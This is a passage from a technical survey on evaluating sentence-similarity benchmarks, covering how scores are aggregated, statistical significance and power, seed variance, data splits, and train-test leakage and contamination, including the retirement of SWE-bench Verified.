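Gao and colleagues recommend concatenation because it mixes topics, as real applications do. That reason applies to a search engine that ranks news, forum posts and captions in one list, because it needs scores that are comparable across sources, but not to a program that only compares headlines with other headlines. Concatenation also lets a system score well by guessing the average score of each source's pairs, without telling those pairs apart. Papers could avoid the choice by publishing both figures, which takes almost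 no extra work once the model has scored the pairs.

Mixed methods had already distorted comparisons between papers. Gao and colleagues recomputed SBERT's average score as 74.85 with concatenation and 73.55 with averaging. For BERT-whitening with NLI data, they got 66.28 with concatenation and 67.59 with averaging. The published scores were 74.89 for SBERT and 67.63 for BERT-whitening, so the first must have been concatenated and the second averaged. SBERT leads by 7.3 points in the published scores, but by 8.6 if both are concatenated and 6.0 if both are averaged. According to Gao and colleagues, the developers of flow also averaged, although they said they had followed SBERT's procedure.

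SimCSE itself came out ahead of these methods either way. Its unsupervised version scored 76.3 concatenated and 76.5 averaged.

### How the contests changed their own totals

The contest organisers had run into the same problem in 2012. Agirre and colleagues first published a ranking based on a single Pearson correlation over all the test pairs. This ranking did not match the results on the individual sources well, and participants proposed two alternatives. The organisers adopted both and dropped the single main measure, a decision they describe as controversial.

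One alternative was to fit a straight line for each source, which moves a system's scores as close as possible to the gold scores, before concatenating. This would repair the first model in the example above, but it uses the answers to do so, and even random scores reach .589. The other was the average of the correlations, weighted by the number of pairs:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

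The ranking depended heavily on the measure. UKP, the team behind the winning DKPro system, submitted a run labelled "plus random". It had the same correlations as the winning run on three sources and close to zero on the other two, which held more than a third of the test pairs. It came 8th on the concatenated measure, with .779, probably because its random numbers for those two sources were at about the right level. On the weighted average it came 71st, with .432. Another run, DSS-alignheuristic, came 60th on the concatenated measure and 21st on the weighted average. The top of the table was more stable, and the winning run came first on two of the three measures and second on the other.

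In 2013, Agirre and colleagues chose the weighted average, citing an analysis that found Pearson correlation with averaging generally suited the task best. They added that some applications might need a different measure. The SemEval pages for the 2014 and 2015 contests both describe mean Pearson correlation as the metric "traditionally employed" in the STS contests, although it was one of three metrics in 2012.

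The 2017 contest covered several languages, so Cer and colleagues averaged over language tracks. They describe the total as the mean of six correlations, from tracks 1 to 5 with the two parts of track 4 counted separately. This excludes a surprise track on Turkish and English, but the printed totals are the means of all seven correlations. HCTI's seven correlations, for example, average 65.98, the figure in the ranking, whereas the six average 65.74. HCTI came third among the teams and MITRE fourth. Under the described rule, MITRE's best run averages 66.17, which would put MITRE third and HCTI fourth.

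The same paper brought back concatenation for the STS Benchmark, which is usually scored with a single correlation over test pairs from six files. The average similarity a model predicts for each file can therefore raise or lower its score. The contests had stopped counting these averages four years earlier.

### Shared evaluation code and fixed versions

Researchers can agree on a procedure more easily when they all run the same program, but the procedure then depends on what the program offers. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) tried to follow the SimCSE procedure but found that SentEval offered only simple and weighted averages for the yearly sets, so they had to write their own code to concatenate the sets. This limit probably also explains why several of the papers that Gao and colleagues examined used averages.

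MTEB now standardizes most of these choices. Every STS task in the Embeddings Benchmark catalogue uses the Spearman correlation of cosines, with no regressor. Each yearly English set is a single dataset, so its score is in effect computed on the concatenated subsets. Gao and colleagues asked others to adopt this procedure in 2021.

According to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), the project also gives separate version numbers to its tasks, datasets, models and the program itself. A correction to a dataset creates a new version instead of silently replacing the old one. For example, STS22.v2 removes pairs with an empty text from the 2022 news set. Readers can therefore tell results on STS22 from results on STS22.v2, much as they can for the two versions of the STS Benchmark.

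Until recently, MTEB's leaderboard collected scores that developers had reported on their own web pages. The maintainers replaced this with a central repository, where developers submit results along with a working implementation of the model and other people can check them. When Chung and colleagues tried to reproduce the old scores, they found several reasons why the same model on the same data could give different results:

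- Some models expect a short label such as "query:" or "passage:" before each text, and others expect a written instruction that changes with the task.
- Some models need special settings for each type of task, or process the texts in more than one stage.
- Some models produce embeddings of different lengths, while others scale them all to length 1.

The labels can greatly affect scores. BGE, a family of embedding models, scored much worse in MTEB than its developers had reported until the maintainers added support for its labels. In STS, neither sentence is a query or a passage, so someone has to decide which label to use. The length of the embedding vectors does not affect STS scores in MTEB, because the cosine divides by the lengths.

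Version numbers help only if people can rely on them. By convention, a small increase in a program's version number means old code will still work. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that some small MTEB releases broke this rule during a large reorganisation, and that frequent users complained. For models that run only on a company's servers, the maintainers also have to trust the company not to change the model without notice.

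According to *MVEB* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark for video, newer versions of the MTEB program store the full settings of each run with its result. They also record the program version for each part of a dataset, so researchers can add a new language without rerunning the old ones. Researchers can label experiments, such as tests with shortened embeddings, to keep them separate from a model's standard results.

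Even with these records, researchers can choose different sets for an average. Gao and colleagues averaged over seven sets. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025), a paper on combining several embedding models, uses ten, including the 2017 contest data, STS22.v2 and a set of Finnish paraphrases. The two papers' "STS averages" are not comparable, even though both use Spearman correlation and share six sets.

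Adding the Finnish set changes which model has the higher average. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* reports averages of 73.75 for GTE-MB and 73.62 for GroVE, including very low Finnish scores of 15.18 and 11.53. Without that set, GroVE leads by 80.52 to 80.26. Both papers also print the score for each set, so readers can calculate new averages over the six sets the papers share.

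## How small a difference between two models the test can detect

Even when two papers use the same test pairs, the same correlation and the same way of combining sources, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance. The 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark are a sample, and every system would have scored slightly higher or lower if the organisers had drawn other pairs from the same files. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

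### The margin around one score

A 95% confidence interval shows the likely size of the error in a measured score. It is a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 samples. Here the true value is the correlation the system would reach on an unlimited number of similar pairs.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the errors around a high one are lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale near its ends:

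$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

On the new scale the errors roughly follow a bell curve, and their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* items, whatever the correlation. To get the interval, one transforms *r*, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations, and converts both ends back with $r = (e^{2z} - 1)/(e^{2z} + 1)$.

For a correlation of 0.81, *z* is ½ ln(1.81/0.19), or 1.127. With 1,379 pairs, the standard deviation of *z* is 1/√1376, or 0.027, so the interval runs from 1.074 to 1.180. This converts back to correlations of 0.79 to 0.83. On the 254 forum pairs alone, the interval for the same correlation is 0.76 to 0.85.

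According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the formula assumes that the items are independent and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. STS scores range from 0 to 5, and in some years the organisers tried to spread them evenly, so the interval is only approximate. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a larger variance, (1 + *r*²/2)/(*n* − 3), for correlation measures that are less affected by extreme values, and statisticians often use it for Spearman correlation too. Here it widens the interval only slightly, from 0.791–0.827 to 0.788–0.830.

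The bootstrap does not rely on the bell curve. A program draws 1,379 pairs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the correlation. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### Comparing two systems on the same pairs

ECNU, the best contest system on the benchmark, scored 81.0, with an interval of 79 to 83. HCTI scored 78.4, with an interval of 76 to 80. One system may still be better than the other even though the intervals overlap, because both were tested on the same pairs. If the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes. A paired test takes this into account.

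Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, recommended such a test for automatic measures of translation quality, which researchers also judge by their correlation with human ratings. It dates from 1959 and carries the name of its inventor, Evan Williams. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two systems' correlations with the gold scores, $\bar{r}$ is their mean, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two systems' own scores, then

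$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,R + \bar{r}^2 (1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$R = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}$$

With this many items, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if *t* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A gap that large would appear in fewer than 5% of samples if the two systems were equally good.

The test can detect a smaller lead when the two systems agree more closely. The table gives the approximate smallest detectable lead, in points out of 100, for systems that score around 81.

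| Correlation between the two systems | Smallest significant lead, 1,379 pairs | Smallest significant lead, 254 forum pairs | True lead needed for an 80% chance of detection, 1,379 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| .90 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| .95 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| .99 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If the two systems had scored separate samples of 1,379 pairs, the lead would have to be about 2.6 points.

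Cer and colleagues don't give the correlations between systems, but ECNU's 2.6-point lead over HCTI is significant across a plausible range of values. The *t* is 3.8 if the two systems correlate at .90, and 2.8 if they correlate at .80.

BIT, the runner-up, scored 80.9. With a correlation of .90 between the systems, ECNU's lead gives a *t* of 0.15, so it is no evidence that ECNU is better. The lead would be significant only if their scores correlated at about .9995, which is hardly possible when ECNU averages seven models and BIT uses a formula based on word rarity and embeddings. Both scores are also rounded, so the unrounded lead could be anything from almost nothing to 0.2 points.

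In the 2017 contest, the organisers applied Williams' test within each language track. They marked the best run and printed in bold every run that was not significantly different from it. They did not do this in the STS Benchmark table. On the 250 pairs of the English track, RTV led with 85.47, followed by DT_Team with 85.36 and ECNU with 85.18. If the runs correlated at .90 with one another, a lead of less than about 2.7 points would not be significant, and none of the top eleven runs, from five teams, would differ significantly from the winner.

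The organisers cite *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) for the test. It describes a free program that by default calculates ten tests for this situation. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, tried all ten on simulated data, with 500,000 samples for each condition. Five found false differences far more often or far less often than the intended 5% of the time. Williams' test was the most accurate of the other five, but it was also inaccurate when the data did not follow a bell curve. With evenly spread scores it found too many false differences, and the problem grew as the correlations rose. STS data probably have this problem to some degree, so a result just past the 5% threshold deserves some doubt, and a bootstrap of the difference is a useful check.

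Graham and Baldwin also warn against ranking systems by the number of rivals they significantly beat. The test is more sensitive when it compares similar systems, so a system that resembles many others collects more significant wins. For the same reason, a research group can often show that its modified system beats the original, while an equal lead over another group's system is not significant.

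### When a test has too few items

A real difference between two models may not reach significance. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of all people prefer. A survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

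Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose one STS system is truly 1 point better than another, and the two correlate at .90. The benchmark would show a significant lead in about 32% of possible samples, those in which chance raised the lead above 1.3 points. The average lead in those samples is about 1.75 points. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will think the improvement is almost twice its real size.

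Card and colleagues estimated the power of comparisons on GLUE. Most GLUE tasks are scored by accuracy, and the usual paired test for accuracy is McNemar's, which uses only the items that one system got right and the other got wrong. Suppose system A beats system B by 1 point on 3,000 items. If there are 150 such items, and A got 90 of them right and B got 60, the lead is significant (*p* = .014). If there are 600, and A got 315 right and B got 285, it is not (*p* = .22).

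Card and colleagues simulated many test sets to find the smallest lead that the test would detect 80% of the time (80% power). They compared the results with the average lead in papers that claimed a new best score. The table shows five of the tasks, with leads in percentage points.

| Task | Test items | Lead needed for 80% power | Average lead claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
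| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (entailment) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was at most about half the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that the tests had adequate power for only 46% of the claimed improvements, and that about 51% of the improvements would have been statistically significant. These percentages are approximate because they had to estimate how often the competing models agreed.

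### Training runs and random seeds

Williams' and McNemar's tests treat each system as fixed. But training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, so running the same training program with a different seed produces a slightly different model and a different score.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this variation together with the variation from the data. They fine-tuned eight pretrained language models on three GLUE tasks, 30 times each. In every run they drew new training, validation and test sets, tried 30 combinations of settings and seed, and kept the one with the best validation score. Across runs, the standard deviation of a model's test accuracy was 1.8 to 2.7 points on RTE, 1.2 to 1.4 on MRPC, and 0.8 to 1.0 on CoLA, a test of whether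 sentences are grammatical. Between two runs, on average 5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order on RTE, 7 on MRPC and 4 on CoLA.

The best two models on RTE averaged 73.6 and 73.1. With that much variation between runs, the second would beat the first roughly four times out of ten if each were run once. Some of the variation comes from changes in the test items rather than from training. Among the settings that Fregonara and colleagues varied, the seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the effect on accuracy, depending on the benchmark, compared with 24% to 32% for the learning rate.

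Running several seeds reduces only the part of the error that comes from training. If $\sigma_{\text{items}}$ is the sampling error of the lead, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is each model's standard deviation between seeds, and *k* is the number of seeds per model, the total error of the lead is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}}$$

For two STS systems that correlate at .90, $\sigma_{\text{items}}$ is 0.67 points. Suppose each system's score also varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one seed each, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 points, and a lead must reach 1.9 points to be significant. With ten seeds each, it must reach 1.4. Even with a thousand it must reach 1.3, because more seeds don't reduce the error that comes from testing on only 1,379 pairs.

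### Redrawing the standard split

Researchers usually train and test on a standard split, a fixed, shared division of the data. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, asked whether published rankings depend on that split. They tried to rerun nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Each had set a record on the same *Wall Street Journal* articles. Three did not compile or run. With the other six, Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, and every difference was statistically significant.

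They then split the articles' sentences at random twenty times and retrained all six programs on each split. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Most of the ranking held. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten another program, LAPOS, by 0.13 points on the standard split, was significantly better in only one of the twenty random splits. On a version of the data labeled by a single annotator, it was never significantly better, and it scored lower than LAPOS in 14 splits.

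Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's lead was fitted to the standard split, and they recommend random splits for comparing systems. The stricter threshold explains some of the non-significant results, but not the 14 losses. The original test may also have overstated the significance of the lead, because it treated 129,654 words as independent items even though a tagger that misreads a headline often gets several neighbouring words wrong.

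Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits have a problem of their own. When sentences from one article can fall into both the training and test parts, the test is easier than new text would be. They compared random splits with newly collected samples of similar text on seven tasks, and performance was worse on the new samples in all seven. The ranking could change too. Removing one layer from a tagger lowered its score on random splits from .962 to .952, but raised it on new text from .927 to .930. (These scores measure the share of a random guesser's errors that the system avoids.)

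Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets. When these are unavailable, they recommend deliberately uneven splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. However, *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a speech recognition study that found random splits more informative than splits designed to be hard.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Random splits test whether a model's lead would hold on more text from the same source, while new samples test whether it would hold on text from other sources. The STS Benchmark does some of both. Redrawing its split at random would put answers from the 2016 forum file into the training set and remove the benchmark's only test on an unfamiliar source.

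### What pooling does for precision

Pooling several years gives 1,379 test pairs, about five and a half times the 250 English pairs of 2017, which makes the interval less than half as wide. Halving it again would take about 5,500 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.1 points between two systems that correlate at .90, the organisers would need almost half a million pairs, while six years of contests produced 15,709.

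These calculations assume that every pair adds new information. But several pairs may describe the same video or quote the same news story, and a system that misunderstands the story will probably get all of them wrong. If items come in groups of *m*, and the errors within a group correlate at *ρ*, a common approximation for the number of independent items they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

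If the 1,379 test pairs came in groups of four with a correlation of .3 within each group, they would give about as much information as 726 independent pairs, and the confidence interval around 0.81 would widen to 0.78–0.83.

The problem also affects how researchers split data. A corpus of Early Modern English has 448 files but only 232 distinct texts, and *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English* (2021) describes eight splits of it that keep each text's files together. The STS Companion sets need the same care because they contain repeated translations. Averaging two MTEB scores that share the 254 forum pairs of 2016 also does not double the evidence.

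A pool also contains few sources, however many items it has. The benchmark's test pairs come from six files, and the interval of 0.79 to 0.83 applies only to more pairs from those files. Scores for each file give some idea of how systems would compare on a new one. If two systems were equally good, the chance that the same one would win on all six files would be 3%. The chance that one would win on at least five would be 22%, so winning five of the six does not settle which system is better.

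Recent work on large language models has begun to separate these kinds of error. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much models' accuracy drops when the wording of a question changes. To see how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, it resamples its six benchmarks, rather than their questions, 10,000 times. Six benchmarks allow only 462 different combinations, so the resulting interval is rough, but it is the right kind of interval for anyone who wants to generalise beyond those six.

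*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, compares models with five people. It places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. Allowing for variation between runs and the small numbers of questions and people, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the model is at the 86th percentile or higher. Variation between runs contributed the least to this uncertainty, so repeating the test many times would have reduced it less than adding questions or people.

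*QuantEval* (2026), a test of financial skills, reports intervals so that readers do not overinterpret small gaps between models. At a 50% success rate, the margin is about 3 points either way on its 855 reasoning questions, but about 12 on its 60 programming tasks. It also reports intervals for how far the results of the models' trading programs were from the correct ones. These cover only the programs that ran, so a model whose programs often fail can still have a narrow interval.

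### What a paper should report

A comparison of two systems needs an interval for the difference between them, not just one for each score. The paper should name the paired test or bootstrap that produced it. García-Pérez found 27 papers from 2023 in psychology journals that had used cocor to compare correlations of this kind, and ten did not name the test. Cocor can show results from up to ten tests, so a researcher could choose the most convenient one.

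A paper should also run each trained system with several random seeds and report the number of runs and the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The best run may owe its score partly to a lucky seed, so it shouldn't be compared with another system's average. If a paper compares many systems, it should state how many comparisons it made and correct for them. Seven systems form 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one of those would look significant even if all seven were equally good. The paper should also report scores for each source, because a lead of 2 points may come entirely from one file.

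The most useful thing papers could add is their system's score for every test pair, which is also one of the easiest to provide. Williams' test requires the correlation between the two systems' scores. García-Pérez notes that papers rarely publish this correlation, and later researchers cannot calculate it from the two systems' overall results. If each paper released its scores for every pair, anyone could run the paired test, recompute the results by source, or try another correlation measure. For the STS Benchmark, each system's file would contain 1,379 numbers.

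## Test items that models have already seen

The calculations in the previous section assume that the model has not seen the test pairs before. If it has already trained on some of them, its score will be too high, and adding test items or random seeds will not correct it. This problem is called leakage when test items, or near copies of them, are in the model's labelled training data, and contamination when they are in the general text used to pretrain a language model. Pooled benchmarks are especially prone to leakage because researchers also still use the yearly sets.

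### One set of captions in two tests

Training on the STS Benchmark can raise a model's score on its test set. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), a model trained only on entailment data scores 77.03 on that set, and one trained on the benchmark's 5,749 training pairs scores 84.67. The gain is fair because the training and test sets share almost no pairs. But testing the second model on the yearly sets of 2012 to 2016, which MTEB and SentEval make easy, is not a fair test because those sets contain some of its training pairs.

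The 2012 video caption test still uses the contest's original 750 test pairs, but the benchmark's organisers did not keep the contest's split between training and test data. In the copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, the first 494 training pairs come from that test, starting with "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off", which have a score of 5. A model trained on the benchmark has therefore seen about two-thirds of the 2012 caption test, with the answers.

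Other files have the same problem. *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge* (Merkx and Frank, 2019) lists the yearly sets in SentEval, which have 12,544 pairs in total. The benchmark's training part contains 4,243 of them, counting the video captions, headlines, image captions and DEFT pairs. It probably also contains about 500 of the 750 MSRpar test pairs, so anyone who uses the benchmark as intended trains on around 38% of the five yearly tests.

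Test items can also leak through the older shared-task data that a benchmark was built from. All 1,379 pairs in the benchmark's test part come from yearly sets that include their gold scores, so anyone who trains on every yearly set trains on the whole test part. SemEval itself offered the 2012 and 2013 sets to the 2014 teams as training data. Cer and colleagues forbid training on the test pairs, but the yearly files are older than the benchmark and do not mark which pairs to avoid.

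### What the overlap does to scores

Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2024), in *Space Decomposition for Sentence Embedding*, ran into this problem while testing a new way to train embedding models. They trained on the benchmark and wanted test sets that it had not touched, so they compared its training part with ten test collections. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity of *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* words in a row. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two texts, then

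$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences that occur in either. For example, "A man is riding a motorcycle" and "A man is riding a horse" each contain three four-word sequences. They share two, "a man is riding" and "man is riding a", and there are four different sequences in all, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

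The table lists their figures for four-word sequences next to the estimated share of each test that is in the benchmark's training part. The estimates assume that the organisers divided each file at random. The last three columns give Spearman correlations for the version of SimCSE trained on entailment data, before and after Ponwitayarat and colleagues trained it further on the benchmark.

| Test set | Share of pairs in the training part | Jaccard similarity | SimCSE before | SimCSE after | Gain |
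|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 32% | .117 | 75.30 | 79.15 | 3.9 |
| 2013 | 40% | .015 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 4.8 |
| 2014 | 49% | .149 | 80.19 | 89.33 | 9.1 |
| 2015 | 37% | .068 | 85.40 | 90.46 | 5.1 |
| 2016 | 17% | .007 | 80.82 | 83.50 | 2.7 |
| STS Benchmark, test part | under 1% | .026 | 84.25 | 87.04 | 2.8 |

The model gained 2.8 points on the benchmark's own test part, which is a reasonable estimate of what it learned about the task. It gained more than three times as much on the 2014 set, half of which it had already seen. Memory may not explain all of the difference. Both DEFT files are entirely in the training part, so the model could also have learned the usual level of their scores, which helps when a single correlation is computed over all sources. Scoring the 2014 set with and without the shared pairs would separate the two effects.

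Leakage can also change which model looks better. Ponwitayarat and colleagues compared SimCSE with a version of SBERT that, unlike SimCSE, had been trained on the benchmark. SBERT scored 2.5 points higher on the 2013 set and 4.1 points higher on the 2014 set, but 1.6 points lower on the benchmark's test set and an average of 7.4 points lower on the collections with little or no overlap.

They therefore based their main results on those collections and moved the yearly sets to an appendix. One of the replacements, BIOSSES, consists of biomedical sentences, and the other, CDSC-R, is a Polish data set. Polish sentences naturally share no word sequences with English ones, but a good score on them is little evidence of how well a model handles English news or forum posts.

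Seeing a sentence without its score seems to matter much less. SICK, the relatedness set, contains many pairs made by altering sentences from the 2012 video captions, according to Merkx and Frank. It shares more word sequences with the benchmark's training part than the 2013 set does (.024 against .015), but training on the benchmark raised SimCSE's score on SICK by only 0.01 points.

### What overlap measures miss

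The Jaccard figures are a poor guide to how many items leaked. If Ponwitayarat and colleagues compared whole collections, as seems likely, the size of the collections limits the result. A test set with 5,000 different sequences could lie entirely within a training set of 50,000, and the similarity would still be only 0.1. Long sentences also count for more. A news sentence of 20 words has 17 four-word sequences, whereas a headline of seven words has four. The only pairs from 2013 in the training part are headlines, which would help to explain why that year's figure is so low. (Their figure for six-word sequences in the 2014 set, .188, is higher than the one for four words. No other set shows a rise, so it may be a misprint.)

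Shared word sequences are also a poor measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. "A woman is slicing an onion" and "A woman is cutting an onion" have no four-word sequence in common, so their similarity is 0, but people scored the pair 4.2. The motorcycle and horse sentences have a similarity of 0.5 and a human score of 1.4.

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, avoid the problem of size by looking at one test item at a time. For each of the *n* test items, they find the most similar training item, and then they average the results:

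$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, \mathrm{sim}(\text{test}_i, \text{train}_j)$$

One study measured the overlap between training and test items as the cosine similarity between their word counts, leaving out very common words. It used a collection of sentences about protein interactions, where several items can come from one document. With a random split, the overlap was 97 out of 100 and a language model called BioBERT scored 77.9. Keeping each document's items together lowered the overlap to 67 and the score to 64.4.

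They also sorted test items by similarity to the training data and scored each group separately. On a task of finding gene names, the score rose from 75.4 in the least similar quarter to 85.9 in the most similar. On film reviews, the four quarters scored between 92.8 and 94.1, with no steady rise, so overlap did not matter much there. Their measure also sometimes overstates similarity. It gives "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a similarity of 100 because it ignores some words, including "not".

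Filters based on shared words can miss many paraphrases. Overlapping questions were removed from ELI5, a collection of questions people asked on Reddit, using a measure that gives rare words more weight. According to *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022), 81% of the test questions were still paraphrases of training questions. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) compared every question with every other by the cosine similarity of their Sentence-BERT embeddings. It confirmed the overlap but found much less of it than an earlier study had reported, since the result depends on the method and on how similar two questions must be to count as the same.

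Searching for leaks with embeddings is also circular, which Elangovan and colleagues call a "chicken and egg problem". To find leaked STS pairs that are worded differently, a researcher needs a program that can rate similarity of meaning, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure. The program may even have learned that ability from the STS Benchmark.

Exact matching also misses copies with small differences in wording. The benchmark's training part contains "A woman is slicing an onion" with "A man is cutting an onion", scored 2.75, and the same pair with "an" misspelt as "and", scored 3.2. If the organisers divided the file at random, other near copies must have been split between the training and test parts.

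Hugging Face's *MTEB leaks and duplications* searched for identical texts within each data set. In the STS Benchmark it found seven test pairs that are also in the training part, two that are also in the development part, and one repeated within the test. Six of the seven have a different score in the training part, so memorising them would not have helped much. The 2012 test set had 206 duplicates, or 6.6%. The audit lists the sets from 2013 to 2017 as "OK" because they have no training part of their own that could overlap with the test. Its documentation warns that a training pair from one data set may be a test pair in another. This happens with the yearly STS sets, and checking one data set at a time can't detect it.

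### Copies in pretraining text

Contamination is harder to check in pretraining data than in labelled training data, which researchers can at least inspect, because developers pretrain large language models on vast amounts of web text and often keep the details private.

The STS Benchmark and its scores have been public since 2017, and people have copied them in many forms. One user's copy on Hugging Face turns each sentence pair into a line of text that starts with "stsb sentence1:", with the score beside it. Another copy there rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so 3.8 becomes 0.76. A filter that looks for rows of the original file might miss both. If a web crawler collects such a copy, a model trained on it to predict the next word can also learn which score goes with which pair. Copies on the web make this likely but do not prove it, because the copy must end up in the training text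 and the model must remember it.

Even a modest amount of memory can matter. Suppose a model would answer a proportion *p* of the items correctly without help, and has memorised the answers to a proportion *c* of them, easy and hard alike. It will then score

$$p + c\,(1 - p)$$

A model that would otherwise score 70% scores 73% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers. This 3-point gain is larger than 1.62 points, the smallest difference that GLUE's paraphrase test can reliably detect, so it would pass a significance test as if it were a real improvement.

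### Training small models on the test

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can score by memorization alone. They used a short version of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite from Stanford University whose test data, metrics and code are public. The short version has ten tests, including one built from a 2014 shared task on machine translation. The researchers trained six small language models, with 23 to 220 million parameters, directly on the test sets.

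In one experiment, each model was trained on a single test and run on all ten. In the other, each was trained on nine tests, with the tenth held back. The table shows some of the second experiment's results for a 69-million-parameter version of BART, next to the best score on the public leaderboard as of 1 May 2025.

| Test | Best model on the leaderboard | Its score | Small BART model |
|---|---|---|---|
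| MMLU (general knowledge) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4o | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| WMT 2014 (translation) | Palmyra X V3 | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science), held back | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2 | 0.0 |

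The small model beat the leader on all nine tests it had trained on, and the smallest version, with 23 million parameters, beat the leader on eight. All three versions of BART scored zero on OpenBookQA, the test held back from training. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four answer choices, so the models had probably not even learned to reply in the required form. A small version of another model, T5, averaged 87.9% on tests it had seen and 5.3% on tests it had not.

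This proves that a high score on a public test is not evidence of ability by itself, because a model with almost no ability can get one. It doesn't show that the leading models of 2025 owed their scores to memory. Hasan and colleagues passed the test data through the smallest model up to 100 times and chose settings that favour memorising, while an ordinary model may be trained on a test item a few times among trillions of other words. They describe their experiment as a worst case and leave open how larger models would behave. The leading models also did well on all ten tests, including those that need several steps of calculation, and a model that had only memorised some of the tests would have much more uneven scores.

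### A benchmark that its maker dropped

In 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software, partly because of contamination. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 public code collections, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it.

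OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of the announcement, is dated 23 February and reports an audit of the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 (16%), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If no one could pass those tests honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would have come increasingly from models that remembered what the faulty tests expected. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

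OpenAI's experience also shows that contamination and bad items are hard to tell apart from the score alone. If the tests had been sound, remembering a fix would still have helped, but models could also have passed without remembering it.

### Remedies and their costs

Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy. STSBenchmark.v2, the cleaned version in MTEB, omits seven more test pairs than the audit flagged, probably because its makers also matched pairs whose sentences were in the opposite order, but they did not clean the yearly sets. Deleting the shared pairs from those sets would leave about 7,800 of the 12,544 pairs, with a much larger proportion of machine translation and dictionary glosses. The Companion sets have a similar mix and are ready to use, so researchers who train on the benchmark can test on them instead.

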